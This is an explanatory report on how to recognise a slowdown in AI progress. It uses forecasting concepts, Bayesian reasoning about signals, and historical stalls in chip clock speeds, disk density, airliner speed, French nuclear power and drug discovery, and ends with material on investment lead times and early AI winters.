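# Negative signposts: how to tell whether AI progress is slowing

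## What a slowdown is and what counts as evidence of one

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2010, as developers trained larger models on more data with more computing power. Governments drafting rules, companies building data centres and students choosing careers have reason to ask how long this will last. A negative signpost is an observation, named in advance, that would raise the probability that progress is slowing. Economists use claims for unemployment benefit in a similar way when they watch for recessions. Claims tend to rise early, although a rise does not prove that a recession has begun.

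At the end of 2026, most measurements show AI progress speeding up. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures of capability. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the evaluators would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

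### Slowdown, plateau, pause and bust

A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate at which the best models' capabilities improve. The models still improve, but more slowly. Applying this definition requires choosing a scale. Evaluators often report a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If the horizon goes from one hour to two, four and then eight over equal periods, the gain in hours keeps growing while the doubling time stays the same. By the usual convention, a constant doubling time counts as steady progress and a longer one as slower growth.

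Whether progress counts as slowing also depends on the period used for comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the doubling time for software tasks at roughly seven months. Globaia shows a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onward. A return from 129 days to seven months would cut yearly growth from about sevenfold to a little over threefold. That would be a large slowdown, but it would only restore the earlier average.

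A plateau is a period in which a measure hardly improves. This can happen because the models have stopped improving or because their scores are already close to the maximum, such as 100% on a test.

A pause is a decision to stop or delay, as when a company holds back a training run for safety reasons. On a chart of released models, it can look just like a plateau. But because a pause reflects people's choices, it provides hardly any evidence about what the technology can do, and progress may resume as soon as the decision changes.

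In a financial bust, investment and share prices fall, but researchers may go on improving models with the chips they already have. Investment can also keep growing while the technology stalls. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) separates economic from technical causes of a plateau. Funders may withdraw if profits do not appear, or researchers may find that the present approach cannot handle some important tasks and lose time switching to another. Leicht expected either kind of plateau to be temporary. Computing power would keep getting cheaper during the lull, so progress afterwards could be abrupt, and governments that had relaxed would have little time to react. This argument assumes that demand from other industries would keep chips improving. If AI companies pay for much of that improvement, a bust would slow chip improvement as well.

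### The S-curve

Many people who expect a slowdown have an S-curve in mind: growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off towards a ceiling. The standard formula is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here f(t) is capability at time t, and L is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never passes. The growth rate k sets how steep the curve is. The midpoint t₀ is the date when the curve reaches half of L and adds the most per month in absolute terms.

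Far below the ceiling the curve is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/k. The proportional growth rate is k(1 − f/L), so it falls from the start, though at first too slightly to notice. If a time horizon starts out doubling every seven months, its growth rate at 10% of its ceiling corresponds to a doubling time of 7.8 months, which would be hard to distinguish from seven in noisy data. About 22 months later it reaches half the ceiling, where its growth rate corresponds to a doubling time of 14 months. Early data therefore determine k fairly well but provide very little information about L or t₀, which is the main difficulty in fitting S-curves to AI data. Progress must probably follow an S-curve eventually, but we can't tell from this when it will slow.

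### From money to capability

The causes of AI progress form a loop. Money buys the chips and electricity that supply compute, the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI models. Compute and researchers' ideas together produce better models, which score higher on tests and do more useful work. These results bring in revenue and new investment. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly attributes the recent leap in capabilities to four trends that reinforce one another, including better hardware.

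In pretraining, a model learns to predict text or other data from a very large collection. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks to compare models tested on different ones.

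The inputs to the leading AI models have grown very fast since 2010. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives yearly growth factors of 2.4 for the number of parameters (the values in which a model stores what it has learned), 2.6 for training data and more than four for training compute. Researchers call the regular relation between these inputs and performance a scaling law. Bengio and colleagues point out that this relation has held while models grew a millionfold, but that it is a pattern in past data and no theory guarantees it will continue.

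Any link can fail while the one before it holds. Companies might buy more compute and get models that are barely better. Models might score higher on tests without becoming more useful, because tests consist of clean tasks and most jobs are messy. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI.

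### Early signals and late ones

Economists sort indicators by when they turn. A leading indicator turns before the thing of interest, a coincident indicator at the same time, and a lagging indicator afterwards. For AI capabilities, an indicator's type depends largely on where it falls in the chain from spending to economic effects. Capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, is a leading indicator because companies have to order chips and power well before they can release a model that depends on them. The ECI and time horizons are coincident, apart from the delay between finishing a model and testing it. National productivity figures lag, possibly by a long time. Revenue lags the models that earned it, but is a leading indicator for the later models it will pay for.

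The lead time of a signpost is how long before a slowdown in capabilities it would appear. A long lead time is preferable, but early signals also tend to be more ambiguous. Capital expenditure, for example, may fall because interest rates have risen or because too many data centres have been built. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, rated trends in compute and capital investment as the more robust signals of where AI is heading. They added that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability, and that markets can be irrational. A flat time horizon across several generations of models would be much harder to attribute to other causes, but by then the slowdown would already be under way.

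### How much one signal is worth

We can use probability theory to weigh these considerations against each other. Suppose an observer puts the chance of a slowdown within two years at 10% and watches for a signal that appears in 60% of slowdowns and 20% of other cases. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if a slowdown is under way divided by its probability if not, which here is 60/20, or 3.

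Out of 100 such situations, ten are slowdowns, and the signal appears in six of them. It also appears in 18 of the 90 that are not slowdowns. Six of the 24 situations with the signal are therefore slowdowns, so seeing the signal raises the probability from 10% to 25%. The calculation is quicker in odds. The signal is three times as likely in a slowdown, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9. Even a fairly good signal leaves a slowdown improbable here, because there are nine times as many situations that can produce a false alarm as there are slowdowns to detect. The absence of the signal is also informative, since it lowers the probability to 4 in 76, or about 5%.

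A second signal of the same quality would triple the odds again, to 9 to 9, or 50%. This holds only if the two signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether a slowdown is under way, seeing one does not change the chance of seeing the other. Suppose instead that the signals are spending cuts by two cloud companies, and that a rise in interest rates tends to cause both. Once one company has cut, the other probably will too, say in 90% of slowdowns and 75% of other cases. The second cut then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises the probability from 25% to 29%. Evidence against a slowdown can overlap in the same way. The three accelerating measures at Epoch AI draw on overlapping sets of leading models, so they count as fewer than three independent findings.

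The numbers in the example are invented. Real ones are hard to get because AI's history is too short to count how often a given signal came before a slowdown. The starting probability is also hard to set, and Hobbs and colleagues deliberately assign no probabilities to their scenarios. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends Lindy's law as a default for processes that nobody understands well. Under this law, a process will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In one common version, the chance that growth ends within the next x years, after T years of growth, is x/(T + x). Counting from 2010, that gives 2/18, or 11%, for the next two years, close to the figure in the example. Counting from late 2024, when companies first released reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering), it gives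 50%. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the choice of starting date, which is open to argument.

A signpost also has to be named before the event, because dozens of data series bear on AI and some of them will disappoint in any given quarter. If an observer follows 20 independent series, each with a 5% chance of a bad reading when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one bad reading is 64%. Someone who picks the signal afterwards has observed only that at least one series looked bad. Even if that happens in every slowdown, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.6, which raises a 10% probability of a slowdown to only about 15%. Naming milestones in advance helps in the same way when tracking progress. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities*, an essay on forecasting, recommends defining specific capabilities on the way to human-level AI, so that people have something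 to check before the cause for alarm is obvious.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of tying automatic responses to such thresholds. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their significance once they are reached. These are good reasons not to let one result trigger a law, but they are weaker objections to using a result to revise a probability. That requires only that the observer write down beforehand what would count as evidence, how early it should appear and what else could produce it.

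### The published lists

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) lists indicators for telling a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a slow one. Newman defines AGI as AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of the economy's work, including any newly created jobs. On the slow path, larger models bring only modest gains, and training in reasoning works mainly on self-contained problems with clear answers. The work AI can't do then limits productivity gains, as Amdahl's law describes. If AI does half of a job instantly but can't help with the rest, the job still takes half as long as before. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, mostly disappoint, and investors may pull back for a time.

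On the fast path, outsiders would see reasoning improve on problems without clear right answers and agents stay coherent over several hours of work. Use would spread beyond early adopters, spending on data centres would keep growing geometrically, and there would be at least one breakthrough a year as big as the arrival of reasoning models. If AGI was close, Newman expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Newman thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, which outsiders might never see. METR's work inside Anthropic has since given them a partial view. According to Globaia, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the company's speedup.

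Newman set aside wars, other catastrophes and deliberate pauses. Newman also quantified few of the indicators, so two readers could disagree about whether an advance was "impressive". A slow timeline is different from a slowdown, because capabilities could improve at an unchanged rate and still fall short of AGI in 2035. When one of Newman's indicators fails, early AGI becomes less likely, but the case for a slowdown may hardly change.

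The OECD scenario "Progress stalls" comes closer to the subject. It is one of four that Hobbs and colleagues developed for 2030, the others being that progress slows, continues or accelerates. In the summary by Bengio and colleagues, a stall could have four causes:

- diminishing returns from larger training runs and more powerful reasoning systems
- limits on access to compute or other critical inputs
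- a significant drop in AI investment
- the absence of major algorithmic breakthroughs

The historical analogue is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Hobbs and colleagues add two further possible causes, public caution and government policy, and note that a technical stall could coincide with high investment. They argue against the scenario on the grounds that some algorithmic innovation is likely before 2030 and that further scaling should bring at least incremental gains. These arguments make a plateau less likely, but they are only weak evidence against a slowdown.

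One of their figures was already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. They had assumed that a stall would leave each time horizon at double its current level, which put software tasks at four hours. Their evidence ran only to October 2025, and by February METR had estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, as Sarma and colleagues report. Progress could still stall, but from a higher level. The scenario describes the world of 2030 and lists causes of a stall, but it gives no way to recognise one in its first year, because it doesn't specify which reading of which measure would reveal each cause. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also describes end states, sorting five futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off.

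Sarma and colleagues did the most to link disputes to evidence. To judge whether present methods suffice for AGI, they would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more do better on genuinely new kinds of problem. Lower loss alone would not settle this dispute, since both camps expect benchmark gains to continue. To judge whether AI will come to accelerate its own development, they would track the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, though the companies hold the best data on this. They doubt that gradual evidence can settle how fast AI will transform the economy, because quick adoption with little effect on productivity is consistent with both slow diffusion and the early stage of fast diffusion.

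The review largely assumes that investment and improvement will persist. It names conditions that could bring a long stagnation, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash, but does not develop that scenario. Its table of indicators accordingly has a column for what progress would signal but none for what a lack of progress would signal. The latter has to be worked out separately because a lack of progress can have several explanations. A flat score on a test of new kinds of reasoning might reflect a limit in the models, faulty questions in the test, or a company withholding its best model.

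## How earlier technologies stalled and what showed first

Modern AI has not yet gone through a well-measured slowdown, so the closest evidence comes from other technologies that improved for decades and then stopped. Five are documented well enough to compare: processor clock speeds, hard disks, airliners, French nuclear reactors and drug discovery. For each, we can ask what ended the trend, what first showed signs of trouble and what specialists were forecasting at the time.

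### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock sets how many steps it performs each second. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, reported that the clocks of Intel's leading chips had become 50 times faster in ten years, a doubling about every 21 months. Better manufacturing multiplied the speed by about 13, and better chip design multiplied it by another four.

The manufacturing gains rested on Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974: transistors can shrink without giving off more heat per unit of area. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and cut its voltage in the same proportion. The area falls to 0.49, so twice as many transistors fit on the chip. Each one also switches in 0.7 of the time, which allows a clock 1.43 times as fast. The power that a transistor uses in switching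 is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), V the voltage and f the clock frequency. With the new values this comes to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49 of the old figure. Half the power now comes from half the area, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before.

Chip makers raised clock speeds faster than this rule allowed. Shekhar Borkar, an Intel engineer, found that speeds had doubled with each generation instead of rising by 43%. By the same arithmetic, doubling the clock speed each generation raises the heat from each square millimetre by 40% per generation, even when the voltage falls on schedule.

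The voltage also could not keep falling. A transistor switches off when the voltage on its gate drops below a threshold, but a little current still leaks through. To keep transistors fast, designers had to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage, and each 0.1 volt cut in the threshold increases the leak roughly tenfold. According to an article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, voltage cuts would have to slow or stop once leakage made up about half of a chip's power. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else follows Dennard's rule, the heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation.

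The share of power lost to leakage was therefore the indicator to watch, and Intel tracked it. Slides by Borkar include a chart, credited to a 2002 conference talk by Intel's chairman Andrew Grove, that shows this share rising from one generation to the next, with the remark "Must stop at 50%". According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the chip industry's forecasts, Dennard's original paper had already noted that leakage does not scale. Dennard co-wrote a 1995 paper predicting that leakage would stay manageable until 2004. The industry's roadmap warned in 1999 of a "Red Brick Wall" that might block further scaling by 2005, and its 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003. Engineers could not tell whether someone would find a way around the wall.

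Gelsinger warned in 2001 that power would become a limiting factor and that business as usual would not work, yet in the same paper he predicted chips running at 20 to 30 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles a second) in 2010. Intel had some reason for confidence, because in 1989 it had forecast just over 0.25 GHz for the year 2000 and the real figure turned out to be about 1.5 GHz. Five more doublings would have given 48 GHz by 2010, so the new forecast allowed for some slowing. People often remember Intel's target as 10 GHz, and AnandTech, a hardware review site, later asked what had happened to "the 10 GHz space", but the 2001 forecast was at least twice as high.

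The break came in 2004, while Intel was developing a chip called Tejas. A former Intel engineer quoted by TweakTown said its target had at one point been above 7 GHz. An early sample reportedly needed 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz, while the chip it was to replace needed about 84 watts at that speed, according to TechSpot. *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips* (Singer, 2004) reported that on 7 May Intel confirmed it was cancelling Tejas and a related server chip and moving to dual-core processors, which put two slower processors on one chip. By October Intel had also dropped a planned 4 GHz Pentium, at a time when its fastest chip ran at 3.6 GHz, according to *Intel stops the clock race* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2004). The lead time was therefore about three years from Gelsinger's warning and less than two from Grove's chart. The industry's roadmap kept projecting rapid growth in clock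 speed in its editions up to 2005, and did not cut the long-run rate to about 8% a year until 2007.

Ten years after the cancellations, Intel's new desktop chip had a base clock of 4.0 GHz, only slightly faster than the Pentium 4 of 2004. But Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* reports that it had about 1.4 billion transistors, compared with the Pentium 4's 125 million, and much more computing capacity within a smaller power budget. Software that could split its work among several processors kept getting faster. Researchers later trained AI models on graphics chips, which work in this parallel way, so the end of faster clocks did little to hold AI back.

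### Hard-disk density

Hard disks seemed to have an even safer future. In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) asked which kinds of memory might replace disks by 2020. As a benchmark, they assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year. A small drive with two disks would then hold about 40 terabytes (TB) in 2020 and cost about $40, or $1 per terabyte.

The largest conventional drives in 2020 held about 18 TB on nine disks, or platters, TechTarget reported. That is 2 TB per platter, whereas Kryder and Kim had projected 20 TB on physically smaller platters. Their main conclusion, that solid-state memory would have difficulty competing on price, was still correct. Conventional drives cost about $27 per terabyte in 2020, according to figures quoted by DSHR's Blog (2020), a blog on long-term data storage, while flash memory would have cost about $85 per terabyte even on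 favourable assumptions.

The cause was the magnetic grains that store the data. Denser storage needs smaller grains, but below a certain size ordinary heat can flip their magnetisation and erase the data. Grains of a more stable material resist the heat, but the drive's write head is too weak to magnetise them. Heat-assisted recording solves this by warming a tiny spot with a laser during writing. Developing it into a reliable product took many years longer than the industry had planned.

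It is hard to name a measure that showed the slowdown before density did. DSHR's Blog (2016) dates the start of the slowdown to 2010. In 2011, floods in Thailand shut factories that made a large share of the world's drives, and prices jumped. For the next year or two, an observer could reasonably have blamed the floods for the whole change. But by 2014, two and a half years after the floods ended, storage still cost more than seven times what the old trend implied, and the floods could no longer explain the gap.

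The industry expected the old pace to return. AIwire (2014) reported that a roadmap from the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium projected growth of 30% a year and drives of up to 100 TB by 2025, with techniques such as heat-assisted recording arriving from 2017. A year later the roadmap again showed 30% growth, now starting the following year, according to a post on DSHR's Blog (2016). The largest drives had reached only about 30 TB when a newer roadmap projected 60 TB for 2028, according to TechSpot.

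Meanwhile, manufacturers partly covered the gap by adding platters. Horizon Technology, a reseller, notes that Seagate's hard drives went from 6 TB in 2014 to 18 TB in 2020, growing 20% a year. The number of platters rose from six to nine, so capacity per platter only doubled, growing 12% a year. More than a third of the growth in capacity came from adding platters. In September 2020, StorageNewsletter's *New Urgency for More Disks-Per-Drive Needed in Nearline HDDs?* reported that suppliers were preparing for drives with ten or more platters in case density gains fell short. A buyer who looked only at total capacity would have underestimated how much progress in the underlying technology had slowed.

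### Airliner speed

The cruising speed of the best airliners nearly tripled between the Douglas DC-3 of 1936 and the Boeing 707 of 1958, from about 180 knots to about 500, growing about 5% a year. Hobbs and colleagues, who model their stall scenario on aircraft, note that this growth then stopped. Close to the speed of sound, shock waves form around an aircraft and drag rises steeply, so going a little faster burns a lot more fuel.

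The British and French Concorde showed that faster airliners were physically possible, carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it held only about 100 of them and burned several times as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747. Its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over land, which ruled out many of the routes that might have been profitable. After oil prices rose in 1973, airlines had even less reason to buy it. Only 14 Concordes entered regular service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France.

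At the end of 1966, the US government chose Boeing to build the 2707, a supersonic airliner that was to carry up to 300 people at 2.7 times the speed of sound. Airlines reserved more than 100, and US aviation officials expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing took the forecast seriously and designed the 747 so that it could carry freight once faster aircraft had taken its passengers. Congress stopped funding the 2707 in March 1971, before Boeing had completed a prototype.

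Warnings appeared well before that vote. In 1964, US officials had military jets produce sonic booms over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them. The estimated cost of developing Concorde rose from at most £170 million in 1962 to £275 million in 1964 and £730 million in 1969. The 1964 warnings came seven years before the cancellation of the 2707.

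The speed of airliners in service had levelled off by about 1960. In the mid-1960s, people took this for the usual gap between generations of aircraft, which was sensible because a successor was under development and airlines were reserving places in the queue for it. They didn't recognise the plateau until the successor failed, a decade after speeds had levelled off.

### Nuclear power in France

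Engineers expected nuclear plants to become less expensive to build as they gained experience. France offered the best conditions for this because one state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered standard reactors in large batches and there was hardly any effective opposition. It built 58 pressurised water reactors, which came to supply nearly 80% of the country's electricity. Yet the later reactors cost much more to build than the early ones, which Grubler (2010) called "negative learning by doing" in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*.

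Costs rose with each series of French reactors. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler 2012) gives a best estimate of 4,900 francs per kilowatt of capacity, in 1998 prices, for the first six reactors. The next two series, of the same size, cost 5,500 and 6,500. EDF then moved to larger reactors, which cost 6,900 and later 8,400, and the last four, of a new French design, cost between 11,000 and 13,300. Average construction time doubled from 63 months to 126. Grubler mostly blames the design changes, which lost the benefits of standardisation, and a decision to stretch out the last projects to preserve jobs and skills.

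French planners had expected a much larger nuclear programme. EDF at first expected France to use 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2000, supplied by 80 pressurised water reactors and 20 fast breeders, which produce new fuel as they run (Grubler 2009, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*). In 1973 an official commission projected 750 TWh, but actual consumption was about 430 TWh. France built one full-sized breeder, Superphénix, and shut it down in 1996 after years of technical trouble. The government began to cut reactor orders in 1982 and 1983, and after 1986 EDF ordered only two more.

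Costs did rise first. The first reactor, at Fessenheim, took two years longer than planned, and by the late 1970s, about five years before the cuts in orders, EDF's internal cost projections were rising. By one French estimate, the real cost per kilowatt rose 50% between 1974 and 1984. The increase caused little alarm, because costs in the United States were rising two to three times as fast and managers expected larger reactors to bring French costs back down. Outsiders could hardly have used the signal, since the actual costs only became public in 2000.

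There are two reasons not to make too much of this case. First, the cost increase may have been smaller than Grubler estimated, since he had to infer the cost of each reactor from yearly spending totals. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used figures that France's national audit court released in 2012 and found a smaller increase, along with evidence that builders learned from repeating the same size and type of reactor. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, also disputes that rising costs are intrinsic to the technology. Second, France stopped ordering reactors because it already had more capacity than it needed, not because of rising costs. Running costs stayed flat, and Grubler calculates that the electricity remained attractively cheap over the whole programme.

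### Drug discovery

In drug discovery, output stagnated for decades while spending soared. The number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950. By 2010 a dollar bought roughly a hundredth as many new drugs as in 1950. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that research tools such as DNA sequencing and computer-aided design became many times cheaper or better over the same period.

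Past success is part of the explanation, because good drugs become cheap when their patents expire, and a new drug for the same disease has to beat them. Companies therefore turn to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which animal and laboratory tests poorly predict what will work in people. Regulators also demand much more evidence than they did in the 1950s, when doctors experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today. Companies tended to respond to difficulties with more money and staff, and they overestimated the benefit of screening chemical compounds faster.

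Anyone who counted drug approvals would have missed this decline, because the number stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010. Financial returns on research also hid it, staying good until about 2000 because growing sales offset rising costs. The ratio of drugs to spending showed the decline from the start, and *Nature* was publishing articles about it by 1980. The ratio therefore fell several decades before financial returns did, which is far too early to help anyone decide when to sell shares or change a research strategy.

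In 2009 Bernard Munos, a strategist at the drug company Eli Lilly, warned that rising costs would at some point become "untenable", according to Pharmaceutical Executive. The decline in research productivity stopped at about that time. Yearly drug approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, while *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* found that large companies' research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose by only 27.9% between 2008 and 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 46 new drugs in 2025, and its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) already listed 46 by 9 October.

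The recovery is only partial. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, and Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he described drugs per dollar as roughly flat since 2010. Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* puts the average cost of developing a drug at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. The forecast return on research at the 20 largest companies was 7.0%, but only 2.9% without the new weight-loss drugs and related medicines.

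### Steady progress with rising effort

Moore's law itself went on for decades without an obvious break, but at a growing price. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured that price in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They split the growth rate of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers working on chips by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wage of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% or so a year. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its original level, a decline of almost 7% a year. The paper found similar declines in the productivity of research on crop yields and medicine, and in the US economy as a whole.

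This suggests how a slowdown might look if research effort stopped growing. Suppose research productivity falls only because chips get better, so it falls more slowly when progress slows. After t years with a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate would be 35% / (1 + 0.068t), where 0.068 is the yearly decline in productivity at the original pace. Growth would start slowing at once and take almost 15 years to halve, but for the first two or three years the slowdown would be hard to distinguish from noise.

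The inputs to AI are growing much faster than this, so steady gains in capability could hide a rapid fall in what each unit of compute contributes. If inputs stopped growing, the effect might then show up sooner than it would have in chips. How much sooner depends on how quickly returns are falling and how much progress comes from better methods.

### Do costs rise before performance flattens?

The five stalls suggest that the cost of each further improvement rises before performance flattens. If this pattern holds, it would be useful for judging whether AI progress is slowing, because costs can often be measured earlier than a lasting change in capability.

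| Technology | Trend | Break | What ended it | First sign and lead time | Forecast and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Doubling about every two years | 2004 | Leakage and heat | Rising power and leakage, one to three years | 20–30 GHz by 2010; about 4 GHz in 2014 |
| Hard-disk density | About 40% a year | 2010 | Unstable magnetic grains, late successor | None clear before the break | $1 per TB in 2020; $27 |
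| Airliner speed | About 5% a year | About 1960 | Fuel, noise and weak demand | Development costs and boom tests in 1964, seven years before the 2707's cancellation but after speeds had flattened | 500 supersonic airliners by 1990; 14 Concordes in service |
| French nuclear power | Five to six reactor orders a year | 1982 | Too little demand for electricity | Cost per kilowatt, about five years, but unpublished until 2000 | 100 reactors by 2000; 58 plus a failed breeder |
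| Drug discovery | Drugs per dollar halving every nine years | Decline ended about 2010 | Competition from old drugs, stricter trials, poor laboratory models | The ratio itself, several decades | "Untenable" costs; approvals then doubled |

Clock speeds fit the rule best. Gelsinger cited an observation by Fred Pollack, also of Intel, that a new chip design typically used twice the area of the old one to deliver 1.4 times the performance. Power consumption was also climbing, and within a few years the increases in both area and power had become prohibitive. French reactors fit the rule in the order of events, although demand rather than cost ended the programme.

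The other three cases fit badly. The cost of disk storage fell at its usual rate until density growth slowed, so both trends slowed at the same time. Jet airliners raised speed and lowered the cost per passenger, so there was no gradual rise in cost to warn that the next step would be so expensive. In drug discovery, costs rose for 60 years before the trend changed for the better.

Moore's law is the strongest counterexample, because progress continued for more than four decades even though it took more research effort every year. If rising resource requirements are normal in maturing technologies, they are weak evidence of a stall. For example, if they preceded 90% of stalls but also occurred in 80% of periods without one, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, and seeing them would raise a 10% probability of a slowdown to 11%. A sudden jump, such as the Tejas sample drawing nearly twice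 the power of its predecessor at the same speed, would presumably be more informative than a steady rise.

Whether a slowdown lasts can depend on whether a successor is ready. Clock speeds had already flattened once, in the mid-1980s. They started rising again after the industry switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that used much less power. By 1995 a standard textbook on chip design was warning that power was becoming a problem for CMOS too, and that this time "there does not seem to be a new technology around the corner". Rising power use preceded a recovery in the first case and a lasting stall in the second, because a replacement was available only the first time. In other industries, the successor arrived late, as with heat-assisted disks, or never found a market, as with supersonic airliners. For AI, this is a reason to watch both how much each gain costs and whether a new method is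 already working by the time the old one becomes expensive.

A signal's usefulness also depends on who can see it. Intel's engineers knew how much power Tejas used before investors did, and EDF knew its construction costs two decades before the public did. An indicator that gives a company five years' warning may give outsiders none. AI will probably have the same problem, because developers know what a training run cost and how much it improved the model before anyone else can test the result.

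The specialists whose forecasts missed were not necessarily careless. Gelsinger understood the power problem, but Intel's previous forecast had been too low by a factor of six, and engineers had overcome earlier limits. Industry roadmaps are also partly targets that companies use to coordinate suppliers, so they tend to assume that someone will solve known problems. Experts can be too pessimistic as well. Official forecasts repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, but it did not.

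All five technologies were chosen because they stalled, so they cannot show how often the same warnings were false alarms. Even their histories include several false alarms. In 1997 Charap, Lu and He calculated that heat would destabilise magnetic recording at about 40 gigabits per square inch, but by 2010 disks on sale held more than ten times that, partly thanks to a new way of arranging the grains. Chips were already running hot in 1985, but clock speeds went on to rise more than 100-fold. To estimate the rate of false alarms, researchers would need to pick a sample of technologies without looking at how they turned out, record when each one's costs began to climb, and count how many kept improving for another ten years.

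## Investment and revenue

The longer companies take to turn money into a model that people can use, the earlier a loss of funding would warn of a slowdown.

### From funding to a new model

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides one of the quickest examples. It announced a $6 billion funding round in May 2024, began training on a new cluster of Nvidia chips in Memphis that July, and released the resulting model, Grok 3, in February 2025. The whole sequence took nine months, partly because xAI put the chips in a disused factory and avoided most of the construction.

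Most AI infrastructure projects take months or years. UBS analysts estimated that buyers waited 8 to 11 months for Nvidia's H100 chip in 2023 and three to four months by early 2024. The developer Crusoe broke ground in June 2024 on a site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI now uses, and the first buildings were running by September 2025. The largest projects take even longer. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of cloud companies' spending, notes that Meta has committed to invest a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects. Meta will start paying to lease the one in Texas in 2028 and the one in Louisiana in 2029.

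Training then takes several months, and testing adds more. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Companies can order chips while the building goes up, so a new model comes out roughly two years after a company commits money to an ordinary new site, and three to five years after it commits money to one of the largest sites.

Changes in spending on chips affect AI development sooner than changes in spending on buildings. About 65% of Google's infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% to data centres. If Google cut its server orders, it would have less compute than planned within about a year, while cancelling new buildings might not affect its models until 2029.

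A cut also takes effect gradually because installed chips keep running. Google expects its servers to last six years. Suppose a company's spending on chips has long grown by 84% a year, the rate at which the capital expenditure of the four largest cloud companies grew in the year to the third quarter. Its stock of chips, valued at cost, then also grows by 84% a year. If spending stops rising, the stock still grows by 46% in the next year and 31% in the year after. If spending halves, the stock grows by 23% in the first year. A freeze in spending would therefore cut the growth rate of compute almost in half immediately, but total compute would keep rising. These estimates ignore chips wearing out and newer chips doing more per dollar.

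### The AI winters

Funders have abandoned AI before, in periods called AI winters. They first withdrew from machine translation. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences using a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. Its developers thought machine translation might be solved within three to five years, and US agencies spent about $20 million on research into it over the next decade.

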